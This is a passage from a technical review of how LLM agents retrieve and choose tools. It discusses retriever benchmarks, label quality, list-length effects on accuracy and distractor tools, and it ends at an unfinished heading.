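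Shi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to each request. For a transcription task, for example, the instruction asks for tools that turn audio into accurate text. With instructions, NV-Embed's completeness rose to 43.4%, and the best re-ranker reached 48.9%. Shi and colleagues credit the models' ability to follow instructions, but BM25, which cannot follow instructions because it only counts shared words, gained even more, from 22.2% to 39.0%. GPT-4o had written most of the instructions to match the target tools' functions, so they contain some of the vocabulary that the requests lack. The gain is therefore better evidence of what a well-worded search could achieve than of how a retriever will handle a real customer's message.

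Training retrievers on tool requests also helps. Each training example included ten wrong tools that NV-Embed had ranked highly, so the retrievers learned to tell similar tools apart. Agents that used these retrievers had pass rates 10% to 20% higher.

It is less clear how far such training carries over to new tools. *STUN-Bench* (2026) tested the retriever that Qin and colleagues had released with ToolBench on a separate set of requests. Using descriptions alone, the retriever found 0.5% of the gold tools it had not trained on, compared with 0.1% by chance. That retriever is a small model from 2023. However, Zhang tested a newer retriever that had also trained on ToolBench and found that it beat a general embedding model on requests that needed several tools, even with all requests derived from ToolBench left out. A company whose tools change every week should still test a trained retriever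 on tools the retriever has not seen.

### Retrieval in late 2026

Zhu and colleagues tested newer retrievers on 7,360 of ToolRet's requests, using a version of the library with fuller tool descriptions. BM25 and NV-Embed, which are also in the 2025 results, give an idea of the progress. The completeness@10 figures are averages over the three categories of tools. In the last column, equivalent tools also count as correct.

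| Retriever | Original labels | With equivalent tools |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 39.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| Tool-Embed-4B, trained on tool requests | 51.2% | 54.2% |

Tool-Embed-4B scores about 12 points higher than the best embedding model of 2025. BM25 does as well as NV-Embed here, so richer descriptions may help word matching more than changing the model does. On web APIs, the largest category, Tool-Embed-4B returned every tool needed for only 37.4% of requests under the original labels.

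Arcade's system found every needed tool for 45.2% of ToolRet's requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25. Partee and colleagues work for the company that sells the system, but they are careful about comparisons. When they ran a standard embedding model in their own test software, its nDCG was 27.3, not the published 22.1, so they compare each system with BM25 run in the same software. Arcade's system improved average completeness by 67% over BM25, and the best re-ranker of 2025 improved it by 54%. This lead is much smaller than the lead in raw scores.

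Some of these discrepancies come from the data. The released version of ToolRet has 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools, more than the paper describes. Its requests need an average of 1.77 tools each, while the paper's figures imply 2.17. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) reports that one source, which supplies 500 requests (6.3% of the total), is malformed. Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. In *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026), a general embedding model ranked the right tool first for 66.7% of requests in StableToolBench, a more reproducible version of ToolBench, but for only 34.9% of a sample of ToolRet's web requests.

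Completeness also varies with the number of tools a request needs, which averages don't show. Zhang split ToolRet's released requests by that number and had each retriever search only the tools from the request's original dataset, which is easier than searching the whole library. The table gives completeness@10.

| Retriever | 1 tool (4,402 requests) | 2 tools (1,937) | 3 tools (1,089) | 4 or more (533) |
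|---|---|---|---|---|
| General embedding model (bge-base) | 67% | 43% | 17% | 13% |
| Embedding model trained on ToolBench | 64% | 53% | 23% | 13% |
| bge-base after a language model splits the request | 66% | 45% | 23% | 17% |

Of the three retrievers, the general model is the best at finding a single tool, but the other two do better when a request needs two or three tools. Because 55% of the requests need only one tool, the overall score mostly reflects that easier task, and the retriever with the best score can be the wrong one for an agent with longer tasks.

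On AppWorld, where every request needs at least two functions, a single search rarely returns them all. BM25's top 16 results did not include a complete set for any of the 345 requests, and two general embedding models returned one in their top 16 for 2.0% and 6.4%. COLT reached 32.8% after training on 90 labelled requests for the same apps. Only one method without such training came close, and it had a language model browse the library for about five minutes per request. COLT's errors were often near misses, with 58% of its missing functions ranked between 17th and 50th. The general embedding models mostly missed the function the request asked for, not just those for the steps leading up to it.

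Zhang used small embedding models, so larger ones might do better. The form of the search request may matter more. Zhu and colleagues used the answer key to split ToolRet's requests into one search per needed tool. This raised the smallest Qwen3 model's nDCG by 12.6 points without any change to the retriever. Real systems have no answer key, but an agent can describe its own steps. In Arcade's trials, the first search by such an agent returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions (93%). That search covered only 100 tools, so the result is weak evidence about how well search would work in a library of thousands.

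### Are the wrong answers really wrong?

All these scores depend on which tools are labeled correct, and a library assembled from many sources contains duplicates. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, five tools in the library can answer a request for historical events on a certain date. Only `QueryHistoryToday` is labeled correct, so a retriever that returns the other four gets no credit.

ToolEX searches for tools equivalent to the labelled ones. For each step of a request, an embedding model proposes 20 tools, and a language model checks whether each does the same job as the labelled tool, answering "no" when unsure. Another model then checks whole combinations, because a login token from one company's tool will not work with another's. Requests ended up with an average of 5.3 acceptable combinations each, where the benchmark had listed one.

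With these labels, the nDCG of the eight general retrievers rose by 4.6 to 8.5 points, and the benefit of training on tool requests shrank. Under the old labels, the two Tool-Embed models led the Qwen3 models of the same size by 6.4 and 7.2 points. Under the new ones, the smaller model's lead fell by 30%, to 4.5 points, and the larger model's by 47%, to 3.8. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the trained retrievers had partly learned which of several equivalent tools the benchmark marks as correct.

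That is plausible, but the new labels may have a bias of their own. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one of the retrievers under test, proposed the candidates. A tool could become an accepted alternative only if this model ranked it highly, which favours Qwen3 models over retrievers that rank tools differently. The three Qwen3 models gained the most from the new labels, by 7.5 to 8.5 points, while the other five general retrievers gained 4.6 to 6.3. The gain from training also shrank most for the model size that proposed the candidates. Some of the 30–47% may therefore come from ToolEX itself. Having a different retriever propose the candidates would show how much.

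Shi and colleagues anticipated the objection and defended the single label, arguing that although many tools look alike, one usually fits best, and a good retriever should be able to identify it. For example, a search tool with a language setting suits someone who wants news articles in Chinese better than a general search tool does.

The argument works when the request contains a detail that only one tool can handle. It is weaker as a defence of ToolRet's labels, because nobody compared most of the tools. According to Zhu and colleagues, a language model usually writes the requests in such datasets, as in ToolBench, for a few sampled tools, which then count as the right answer. Merging the datasets places each request among thousands of tools that weren't considered when it was written. The labelled tool is certainly suitable, but nothing shows that it is the best. The better results of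 ToolBench agents with equivalent tools, mentioned above, are also evidence against the single label, though ToolEX never ran the tools it accepted.

On balance, single labels make retrievers look worse than they are, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. Even with the generous labels, the best retriever in the test missed at least one needed tool for 46% of requests. In AppWorld, experts labelled which functions can supply each input and found alternatives for only 48 of 3,801 inputs, so uncounted duplicates cannot explain the very low scores there.

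### Test requests are wordier than real ones

Unrealistic requests can push scores in the other direction. ToolBench's requests tend to be long stories that spell out each step and echo the tools' documentation. In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 500 shorter requests for the same library, such as "Create a branded short link for our product page".

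One unusual kind of retriever is a language model that has learned the whole tool library. Each tool becomes a new word in the model's vocabulary, and the model answers a request by generating that word. After training on about 195,000 wordy requests, one such model had a recall@50 of 95.7% on ToolBench's single-tool test requests but only 43.8% on short requests. Across eight versions of the model, the drop was between 50 and 64 points. Other retrievers did better on the short requests, with recall rising from 27.8% to 32.4% for BM25 and from 47.0% to 55.6% for an OpenAI embedding model.

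The trained models had evidently learned the style of the requests. When Hathidara and colleagues retrained the first one on short requests, it scored 87.8% on new short requests, but its score on the wordy ones fell by 9 points. The improvement in BM25 and the embedding model is harder to interpret, because the short requests often have several accepted answers. But it gives no reason to think that wordy requests inflate the scores of general retrievers, which make up most of the ToolRet results. The objection applies mainly to retrievers trained on the kind of request used in the test. A ToolBench score above 90% from such a retriever predicts little about how well it would work for real users.

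### How many tools to show

A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool, but this would be true even if the retriever ranked tools at random. If one tool among 370 is right, 5 random tools include it 1.4% of the time and 50 random tools 13.5% of the time. Repantis and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a measure that corrects for this, called Bits-over-Random. For a library of N tools, of which R are right, and a list of K tools, the probability that a random list contains at least one right tool is

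P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one right tool, this is simply K/N. If the retriever succeeds with a frequency of P_obs, its score is

bits over random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

A score of zero bits means the search does no better than chance, and each additional bit means its success rate is twice as high relative to chance. Once the success rate stops rising, doubling the length of the list lowers the score by one bit.

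Repantis and colleagues also turned the measure into a reward for training a small program that chooses how many tools to show for each request. The program goes down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time and uses the scores to choose whether to stop or continue. If the right tool is on the list when it stops, the reward is −log₂(P_rand), which is larger for shorter lists. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

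The first test used 370 functions from BFCL, with BM25 as the retriever. A fixed list of 50 functions contained the right one for 90.8% of requests. The program achieved 90.3% with an average of 7.4 functions. By the formula, the program scores about 5.5 bits and the fixed list 2.7. At about 200 tokens per description, the program also saves more than 8,000 tokens per request.

On ToolBench, the program did slightly worse than always showing the five top-ranked tools. It found the right tool for 61.9% of requests while showing an average of 4.4 tools, compared with 64.7% for the top five and 77.3% for the top 20. It did better than the top five when the right tool ranked between 6th and 20th. It found the tool for 16.7% of those requests, all of which a list of five misses. This version of ToolBench's library has 3,251 tools, but each ranking covered only the right tool and 49 similar ones,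 so the test is weak evidence about searching the full library.

Finding the tool helps only if the model then picks it. Repantis and colleagues gave the lists for 120 BFCL requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to choose exactly one function from each. They retrained the program for this test, and its lists were shorter than before. The last column of the table shows their formula applied to the results.

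| List | Right function shown | Claude picks it when shown | Overall success | Bits over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 function | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| Program's choice, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| Always 5 functions | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

Claude chose more accurately from the shorter lists, partly because the program's lists contained the right function less often, and probably on the easier requests. The difference looks largest where the right function ranked second to fifth. On those requests, Claude picked it 76.8% of the time when the program's list contained it, and 60.9% of the time from the fixed list of five. But the program's lists contained it for only 62.3% of those requests, so Claude's overall success with them was about 48%, below the 60.9% for the fixed list.

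The measure ranks the three options in the reverse order of their overall success. The two best differ by only two requests out of 120, but a single function is clearly too few, and it gets the most bits. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because when the top result is already right more than half the time, a list of two or more cannot be twice as successful, so the score falls with every doubling. With a better retriever on BFCL, the program learned to show 1.4 functions on average and found 85.0%, although always showing five would have found 97.5%. For most applications, saving fewer than four descriptions does not justify losing 12.5 points. The measure is useful for exposing a high success rate that comes only from a very long list, but it should not be used alone to set the length.

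Other methods set the cutoff from the search results instead of returning a fixed number of tools. *MagicSelector* uses the largest drop in the re-ranker's scores and a break in meaning between neighbouring tools. A tool like `look_up_order` may well still fall below the cutoff, because it has little to do with the wording of the request.

In all of the tool tests by Repantis and colleagues, each request had a single right tool. When a task needs several, a random list is much less likely to include them all. Five random tools from the shop's library of 1,000 would include all three that the refund needs about once in 17 million draws, and even 500 random tools would do so only 12% of the time. Since a list of 50 or 100 tools is so unlikely to succeed by chance on such tasks, the case for a shorter one has to rest on the cost of the extra tools and on whether they lead the model to make mistakes.

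## Does a longer list of tools hurt when the right ones are on it?

A longer list usually hurts, but how much depends on the model. Small models from 2024 lost almost their whole score when given several hundred tools. Tests of newer models in 2026 mostly found losses of ten points or less, as long as the list fit in the prompt. A few models have done better with a longer list, apparently because it gave them a second way to solve a task.

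### Why extra tools might do harm

A longer list gives a model more chances to pick the wrong tool. In Repantis and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the retriever ranked the right function first for 78 of the 120 requests, so every list for those requests contained it. Claude succeeded on all 78 when it saw only that function, but on 94.9% when it saw four others as well. Five schemas make a short prompt, so length can't explain the four failures. Random extra tools seem to matter less at this scale. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' long-term memory, a model picked the right tool 94.5% of the time when that was the only tool offered and 93.5% when four random tools were added.

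A long prompt can also make a model worse at using any one part of it, even when there are no extra tools to choose from. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) gave models the output of a travel site's tools and asked about one record in it, such as the cleanliness rating of a particular rental car. As the output grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's share of right answers fell from 69% to 64%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74% to 35%. These results are for answers near the start of the output. Every model did better when the answer came later.

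Long lists also take up room that the task needs. *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4 with 50 to 800 made-up tools. The model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, holds 200,000 tokens. With up to 300 tools, ordinary schemas worked about as well as compressed ones. At about 494 tools, the ordinary schemas overflowed the window and the score dropped to zero. With compressed schemas, the model got 90% right with 500 tools and 100% with 800. The long list therefore did no visible harm until it no longer fit in the window, though made-up tools may be easier to tell apart than a real company's tools.

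Real schemas can fill the context window much sooner. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), a paper on measuring search quality, mentions a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. At that rate, about 210 tools would fill Claude Sonnet 4's window.

A tool list that exceeds a model's limit can be cut short without an error message. In a test in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, the software listed the tools alphabetically for Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, and cut off whatever exceeded the model's limit. With a library of 7,278 tools, it silently dropped 4,023. In that test, the long list may seem to have distracted the model when the needed tool was missing from it.

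Some providers limit the number of tools, however short their schemas are. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Assistants interface, which allowed up to 128 tools. MCPVerse reports the same limit for GPT-4o and Kimi-K2. In the coding application Cursor, the limit was 40, according to a user's forum post, *Proposal for an MCP-RAG System in Cursor IDE*. Such limits can change quickly, so these figures may be out of date.

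A tester can get around a limit on the number of tools by pasting their schemas into the prompt as ordinary text and asking the model to write its calls in a set format. This is called *prompt-based calling*, and using the provider's tool feature is called *native calling*. Prompt-based calling gives the model more tools but changes how it has to call them, which makes the results of the best-known experiment on long tool lists harder to interpret.

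### MCPVerse

Lei and colleagues had human annotators write 250 tasks for real MCP servers. An easy task is to find the city of an IP address. A harder one is to compare the free cash flow of Amazon and Nvidia, then get a tax rate from the stronger company's income statement. A language model or a script checks only the result, so the model being tested can pass using tools the annotator did not think of.

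The models worked in up to three modes:

- *Oracle* mode provides only the servers on one annotated route to the answer.
- *Standard* mode provides 32 servers with 218 tools, whose schemas take up about 44,000 tokens.
- *Max-Scale* mode provides all 65 servers with 552 tools.

The table gives success rates in percent from the first version of the paper, averaged over three levels of difficulty. An asterisk marks prompt-based calling, and a dash means the schemas did not fit.

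| Model | Oracle | Standard (218 tools) | Max-Scale (552 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 57.8 | 61.0 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.8 | 50.3 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 48.3 | 47.3 | 42.3* |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.9 | 42.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6 | 37.6 | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 33.3 | 22.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 26.8* | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 55.8 | 16.3* | – |

Among the six models that used native calling in both of the first two modes, the effect of the longer list ranged from a gain of 3 points for Claude to a loss of 12 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, has the same 64,000-token context window as V3 but lost almost nothing, so the window's size can't fully explain V3's loss.

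GPT-4o and Kimi-K2 had the largest falls, but both models also switched to prompt-based calling when the list grew, so their falls reflect both changes. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o used prompt-based calling in both modes and scored 46.0% in Oracle mode and 26.8% in Standard mode, a loss of 19 points instead of 24.

GPT-4o would probably have lost fewer than 19 points with native calling, because prompt-based calling seems to make long lists harder to use. DeepSeek-V3 lost 19 points with prompt-based calling and 12 with native calling, and Qwen3-235B lost 16 and 6. Claude could hardly use prompt-based calling. It scored 18.3% even in Oracle mode, and Lei and colleagues found that it often invented the tools' responses instead of waiting for them.

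A revised version of the paper, from October 2025, adds newer models. GPT-5 falls from 68.1% to 23.4% there, but the lower score again comes from prompt-based calling, so it says little about how well GPT-5 copes with a long list. Two other models give a more useful comparison:

| Model, revised version | Oracle | Standard | Max-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.3 | 62.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 31.6 |

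Claude lost 18 points with all 552 tools in this version but none in the first. The schemas take up about 147,000 tokens of its 200,000-token window, which leaves little room for the results of a long task, but this was also true in the first version. The servers are live and their operators add and remove tools, so results may differ from month to month. The revised tables also seem to contain a copying error, because one row of GPT-4o's figures is identical to one of Gemini-2.5-Pro's, while the two models' rows differ in the first version.

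### How extra tools can raise a score

Lei and colleagues attribute Claude's gain in Standard mode to the alternative tools on the longer list. In one task in Oracle mode, Claude passed text to a tool that expected true or false, received an authorization error, and gave up. On the same task in Standard mode, it made the same mistake but then switched to another tool, `fetch`, and solved the task.

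The oracle toolset thus made Claude look less capable than it was. When an annotator provides only the tools for one route, a model that gets stuck on that route can't try another. The benefit of extra tools can appear only if the scoring accepts other routes. DynamicMCPBench gives credit only for tools on its list, so it would miss most gains of this kind.

Alternatives help only a model that keeps trying. On tasks of medium difficulty, Claude's average dialogue grew from 9.8 turns in Oracle mode to 12.3 in Standard mode. GPT-4o's average fell from 10.5 to 3.8, though the change to prompt-based calling may have caused some of that drop.

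It is less certain that extra tools raise average scores. Based on the percentages, Claude solved about eight more of the 250 tasks in Standard mode in the first version, but this gain disappeared in the revised version. Qwen3-235B-2507 gained more, at 8.4 points, but chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 9 points if the two modes are treated as independent samples. Qwen's gain also stands out partly because it is the largest among many models. The `fetch` example shows that an oracle toolset can understate a model's ability, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

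### Tests that change only the list

In their main experiment on long lists, Kate and colleagues took 858 requests from BFCL and padded each request's tool list with random functions from other requests. The prompts ranged from about 8,000 tokens (49 tools on average) to 120,000 tokens (741 tools). The right function appeared at different positions in the list. A call counted as correct if it named the right function with acceptable arguments.

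The table shows results for the simplest group of requests. The position of the right function made a large difference in the longest lists, so the last column gives the range of results across positions.

| Model | Best score at any length | Score with about 741 tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 74–83% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28–71% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12–57% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 14–45% |
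| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 19–32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9–17% |

ToolACE-8B's score varied by 43 points even though the list stayed the same length, which is good evidence that attention matters as well as the number of options. ToolACE, BitAgent and the larger Llama did better when the right function came late in the list. Granite, a small IBM model, did worst when the right function was in the middle.

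The models mostly made small mistakes, such as a wrong argument, when the list was short, but many stopped producing valid calls when it was long. When Mistral Large was asked to find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it ignored the tools and subtracted 12 repeatedly, producing more than 3,000 tokens without reaching an answer.

These losses may be somewhat overstated. Kate and colleagues removed only functions with duplicate names, so a model could choose a distractor that did the same job as the right function and still be marked wrong. The models are also old by now, all dating from 2024 or early 2025, and several have only 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

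A similar test from September 2026 separates the effects of model size and list length more clearly. In *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, Caldeira (2026) merged the functions from one part of BFCL into a single list of 443, about 60,000 tokens long. Models from 2024 answered 200 requests, once with the whole list and once with about ten retrieved functions. The table gives the share of requests for which they named a correct function.

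| Model | About 10 retrieved functions | All 443 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.5% | 2.5% |

The two small Llamas usually failed to write any valid call, while Qwen could write calls but often chose the wrong function. The largest model lost 12 points. The harm from the extra functions is at least as large as these differences, because the retriever can miss the right function, which is always on the full list. The 8-billion-parameter Llama did better with ten functions than the 70-billion-parameter one did with all 443, which makes filtering attractive to anyone who has to use a small model.

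Gan and Sun (2025), in *RAG-MCP*, tested much longer lists, but their design makes the results hard to use. On 20 web-search tasks, they hid one suitable MCP server among up to 11,100 candidates. Success was above 90% with fewer than 30 candidates, mixed between 31 and 70, and rare beyond about 100. Their registry held only about 4,400 servers, too few for 11,100 different candidates. They also attribute the failures to imprecise retrieval, so it is unclear whether they measured how well a model reads a long list or how well a search component works.

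A second experiment in *RAG-MCP* has a similar problem. A Qwen model picked the right server 43.1% of the time when a retriever gave it one schema, and 13.6% when it supposedly saw every candidate. But the prompts with every candidate averaged only 2,134 tokens, about twice as many as the prompts with one and too few to hold hundreds of schemas. The paper therefore gives little support to the idea that models fail beyond about 100 tools.

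The BFCL tests require the model to make a call. In practice, a model can also leave its tools unused, and a long list may make that more likely. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lets agents operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard or through 158 tools. Normally a search filters the tools to suit the application in use. Without the filter, Gemini-2.5-Pro had all 158 tools on its list, and its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

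The whole loss came from the 250 tasks that tools make easier. On these, the share that Gemini solved with a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%, while the share it solved without one rose from 4.5% to 5.6%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the long descriptions made the model less likely to use tools, and the figures fit that explanation. But just shuffling the order of the filtered tools raised the score from 20.5% to 22.7%. Nearly all of that gain came from tasks where tools save no effort, which is hard to explain and suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

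Another chart in the same paper shows Claude 4 Sonnet's success falling sharply as the number of "available" tools rises. The paper counts only tools that would speed up the task as available, not every tool on the list, so the chart doesn't test the effect of list length. Tasks with many such tools are harder to begin with, and Claude's success on them also fell when it could use only the mouse and keyboard.

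### Is the penalty shrinking?

Lists of a few hundred tools probably don't hurt larger models as badly as they hurt the small Llamas. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, solved nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools. With 2,000 tools, the schemas no longer fit in its context window and it solved none. A test of ten tasks could easily miss a loss of ten points, but not a collapse like that of the small Llamas.

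Results are similar for longer lists. MiniMax-M3 lost 8 points on DynamicMCPBench with 1,168 tools, though the margin of error was wide. On MCP-Atlas, none of the three models that Mazhar and colleagues tested scored lower with the top 500 tools than with the top 50, but the longer list also contained more of the tools the models needed.

Some newer models do better with the full list of tools than with a subset chosen by a retriever. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark with many interdependent tools, this was true of Gemini-3-flash and Claude Opus 4 for both retrieval methods tested. The retrievers tended to leave out tools needed for intermediate steps. They used a small embedding model, so a better retriever might have changed the result.

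*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks about natural hazards and the climate system, found a clearer penalty. Its agent started with six general tools, including search and a way to run Python code. When specialist tools brought the list to 170, the score fell by 9.8 points and the agent used 19% more tokens. The score did not fall steadily with each addition, although one might expect it to if prompt length were the problem.

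*EarthVerse* explains that the specialist tools make different assumptions about units, variables and averages, and that the agent combined their results as if they were comparable. One tool might report rainfall per day and another per month. Each call can be reasonable on its own, so a test that asks a model to pick one right function would not reveal this problem. A model could still make this mistake even if it read long prompts perfectly.

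Small models still have trouble with very long lists. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, Nova Micro handled up to about 500 tools, but beyond that it lost 13 points each time the list doubled. The threshold comes from one model and 100 requests, and according to the paper, it shifts with the size of the context window.

None of these studies tested successive generations of a model on the same tool lists, so the evidence for improvement comes from comparing results across different tasks and scoring rules. The studies also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. A direct test would run old and new models from the same family on a few hundred tasks, with native tool calling throughout. Every needed tool would be on the list, and distractors would be added in stages.

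Longer tool lists have a clearer effect on token use and running time than on accuracy. When *Beyond Plain MCP* increased the number of tools from 42 to 200, Qwen3.8-27B solved as many tasks as before, but the average task went from 87,000 tokens to 164,000 and from 10 seconds to 22.

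## Do similar-looking tools mislead models more than random ones?

In tests that accept only one labelled tool, similar-looking tools lower scores far more than random ones do, by 24 to 32 points in the two clearest comparisons. In a large test that scores whole tasks by their effects, it made no measurable difference whether the extra tools were similar or random. That test used stronger models, but it also made a wrong choice easier to undo. Some choices marked wrong in the other tests were probably acceptable.

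### How to make a hard negative

To choose a random distractor, the tester draws any tool from the library that the task doesn't need. To find hard negatives, the tester ranks the library by similarity to the gold tool, usually by comparing embeddings of the descriptions, takes the nearest tools, and removes any that would also solve the task.

Removing similar tools that also do the job is the difficult part. Suppose the shop's library also has a tool named `create_credit`, described as "Creates a credit for an order", and it is the nearest neighbour of `issue_refund`. If it sends money back to the customer's card, a model that picks it has done the job. If it adds the amount to a store account, it is a good hard negative, because the customer wanted money and gets store credit. The name and description fit both cases, so the tester has to run the tool on a test order and see which records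 change.

A tool with the right effect can still be wrong for the task. If `create_credit` pays the card but works only before an order ships, it can't refund a kettle that has already arrived. If each tool's preconditions are written down, a tester can catch such cases by comparing them with the state of the task. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of more than 100 robot tools a card that lists its function, its inputs and outputs, and the conditions under which it applies. In the paper's selection test, the model sees four tools, exactly one of which is right. The wrong ones include both similar and irrelevant tools, so the overall score can't show which kind misleads the model more.

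Leaving equivalent tools in a test causes right answers to be marked wrong, but removing too many similar tools also removes the most confusing distractors. Kamiński and colleagues remove near-duplicates when they select hard negatives for DynamicMCPBench. NESTools, a benchmark in which one tool's output feeds into the next, goes further. It gives each gold tool five distractors, filtered so that their names are unlike the gold tool's, according to *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* (2026), a paper on tool selection in large libraries. This avoids some disputes about the right answer, but tools with different names can still be close in meaning.

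How similar two tools look also depends on the quality of their descriptions. *Too Many Tools, Too Much Confusion?* used a language model to expand each description and add sample questions that the tool could answer. This reduced the number of near-collisions, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.90, by 41.9% without changing the tools themselves.

### Two tests in which similarity mattered

*Mem2ActBench* has 400 tasks that each need a single tool call with arguments from earlier conversations. A user might ask for a flight within "the budget I mentioned earlier". The main experiments give the model the right tool, but a side test adds one or four distractors, either random tools or those closest in meaning to the right one.

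| Tools shown | Right tool | Right tool and all arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool only | 94.5% | 18.25% |
| 1 random distractor | 95.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 similar distractor | 78.0% | 16.5% |
| 4 random distractors | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| 4 similar distractors | 69.75% | 14.25% |

Random distractors did almost nothing. The four similar ones cost 24.75 points, and the most similar tool alone accounted for two thirds of that.

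The model's score for arguments, which gives partial credit, also fell, from 29.9 with only the right tool to 22.6 with four similar distractors. The paper takes this as a sign that similar tools interfere with the arguments even when the model has picked the right tool. Its exact-match figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the model picked the right tool less often. With no distractors, it got every argument right on 73 of the 378 tasks where it picked the right tool (19.3%). With four similar distractors, it did so on 57 of 279 (20.4%), so it was no worse at filling in the arguments once it had the right tool. The partial-credit score fell almost in proportion to the share of right tools, as it would if every wrong tool counted as zero.

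These figures also show that a wrong choice can matter little when a task is hard for other reasons. With the similar distractors, the model chose the wrong tool on 99 more tasks but completed only 16 fewer.

The other comparison comes from *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three small Qwen models with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One was the paper's own method, which rewards a model's tool calls separately from its final answer. The paper then tested the models with 20 to 150 tools available. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the models trained with the new method. The models trained with the other method showed the same pattern.

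| Tools shown | 3B: random | 3B: similar | 7B: random | 7B: similar | 8B: random | 8B: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.4 | 35.8 | 70.3 | 38.6 | 73.1 | 41.4 |
| 50 | 58.5 | 32.1 | 63.8 | 34.5 | 67.5 | 36.6 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 33.0 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 150 | 44.1 | 25.1 | 51.3 | 28.2 | 58.4 | 31.4 |

Without added distractors, the three models solved 76% to 79%. All three did worse with 20 similar tools than with 150 random ones, so for these models similarity mattered more than the length of the list.

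The gap between similar and random tools narrowed as the lists grew, from 31 or 32 points with 20 tools to between 19 and 27 with 150. This makes sense because the hundredth most similar tool may not be very similar, and a long random list is more likely to include a lookalike by chance. However, the rows don't cover exactly the same tasks, because with 100 or more tools, Zhan and colleagues left out tasks whose prompts no longer fit in the models' context windows.

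Zhan and colleagues' scoring may also exaggerate the effect of similar tools. A program compares the model's calls with a recorded solution, including tool names and arguments, and passes a run that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. A model that solves the task using an equivalent tool with a different name will usually fail. They acknowledge that this matching can undervalue other valid solutions.

A list of 20 similar tools lowered the models' scores by about 40 points, and adding another 130 tools lowered them by only about ten more. Real confusion would produce this pattern, because the most similar tools are the most confusing. Scoring that fails to recognise duplicate tools would also produce it, because the duplicates would be among the most similar tools. We therefore can't tell from this pattern how much of the loss comes from scoring.

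### A test in which it made no difference

Before testing models on DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues registered a prediction that hard negatives would raise the rate of "server-attribution errors" by at least 15 percentage points compared with random distractors. A model makes such an error when it calls the right tool on the wrong server, for instance a legal database's `search` tool when the task needs the one for scientific papers.

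They ran GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 350 tasks with each of six kinds of distractor. The tools needed for each task were always available. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Distractors | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59 | 55 |
| Most similar descriptions (hard negatives) | 56 | 58 |
| Similar tools from another domain | 58 | 59 |
| Same name on another server | 61 | 57 |
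| Other tools on the same server | 60 | 59 |
| A mixture of these | 57 | 57 |

For both models, the server error rate was zero with random distractors and 0.6% with hard negatives. This is a difference of two tasks in 350, while the prediction required a difference of more than 50 tasks.

Accuracy didn't move in a consistent direction either. With hard negatives instead of random tools, GLM-5.1 lost three points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained three. Treating the conditions as independent samples gives each difference a margin of error of about seven points, so the test could have missed a small loss, but not one as large as those in the two tests above.

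Kamiński and colleagues ran a second experiment with five models, varying the share of distractors that were alternatives to the needed tools from none to all. Accuracy stayed flat and server errors stayed at about 1%, even when every distractor shared a name with a needed tool.

Tasks designed as traps were not especially hard. Averaged over the benchmark's 24 models, pass^3 was about 40% on tasks with a tempting wrong tool or the same tool name on several servers, compared with about 14% on tasks that combine tools from several servers. Trap tasks are easier in other ways, since they usually concern a single tool, but these results show that lookalikes are not the benchmark's main source of difficulty.

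### Why the results differ

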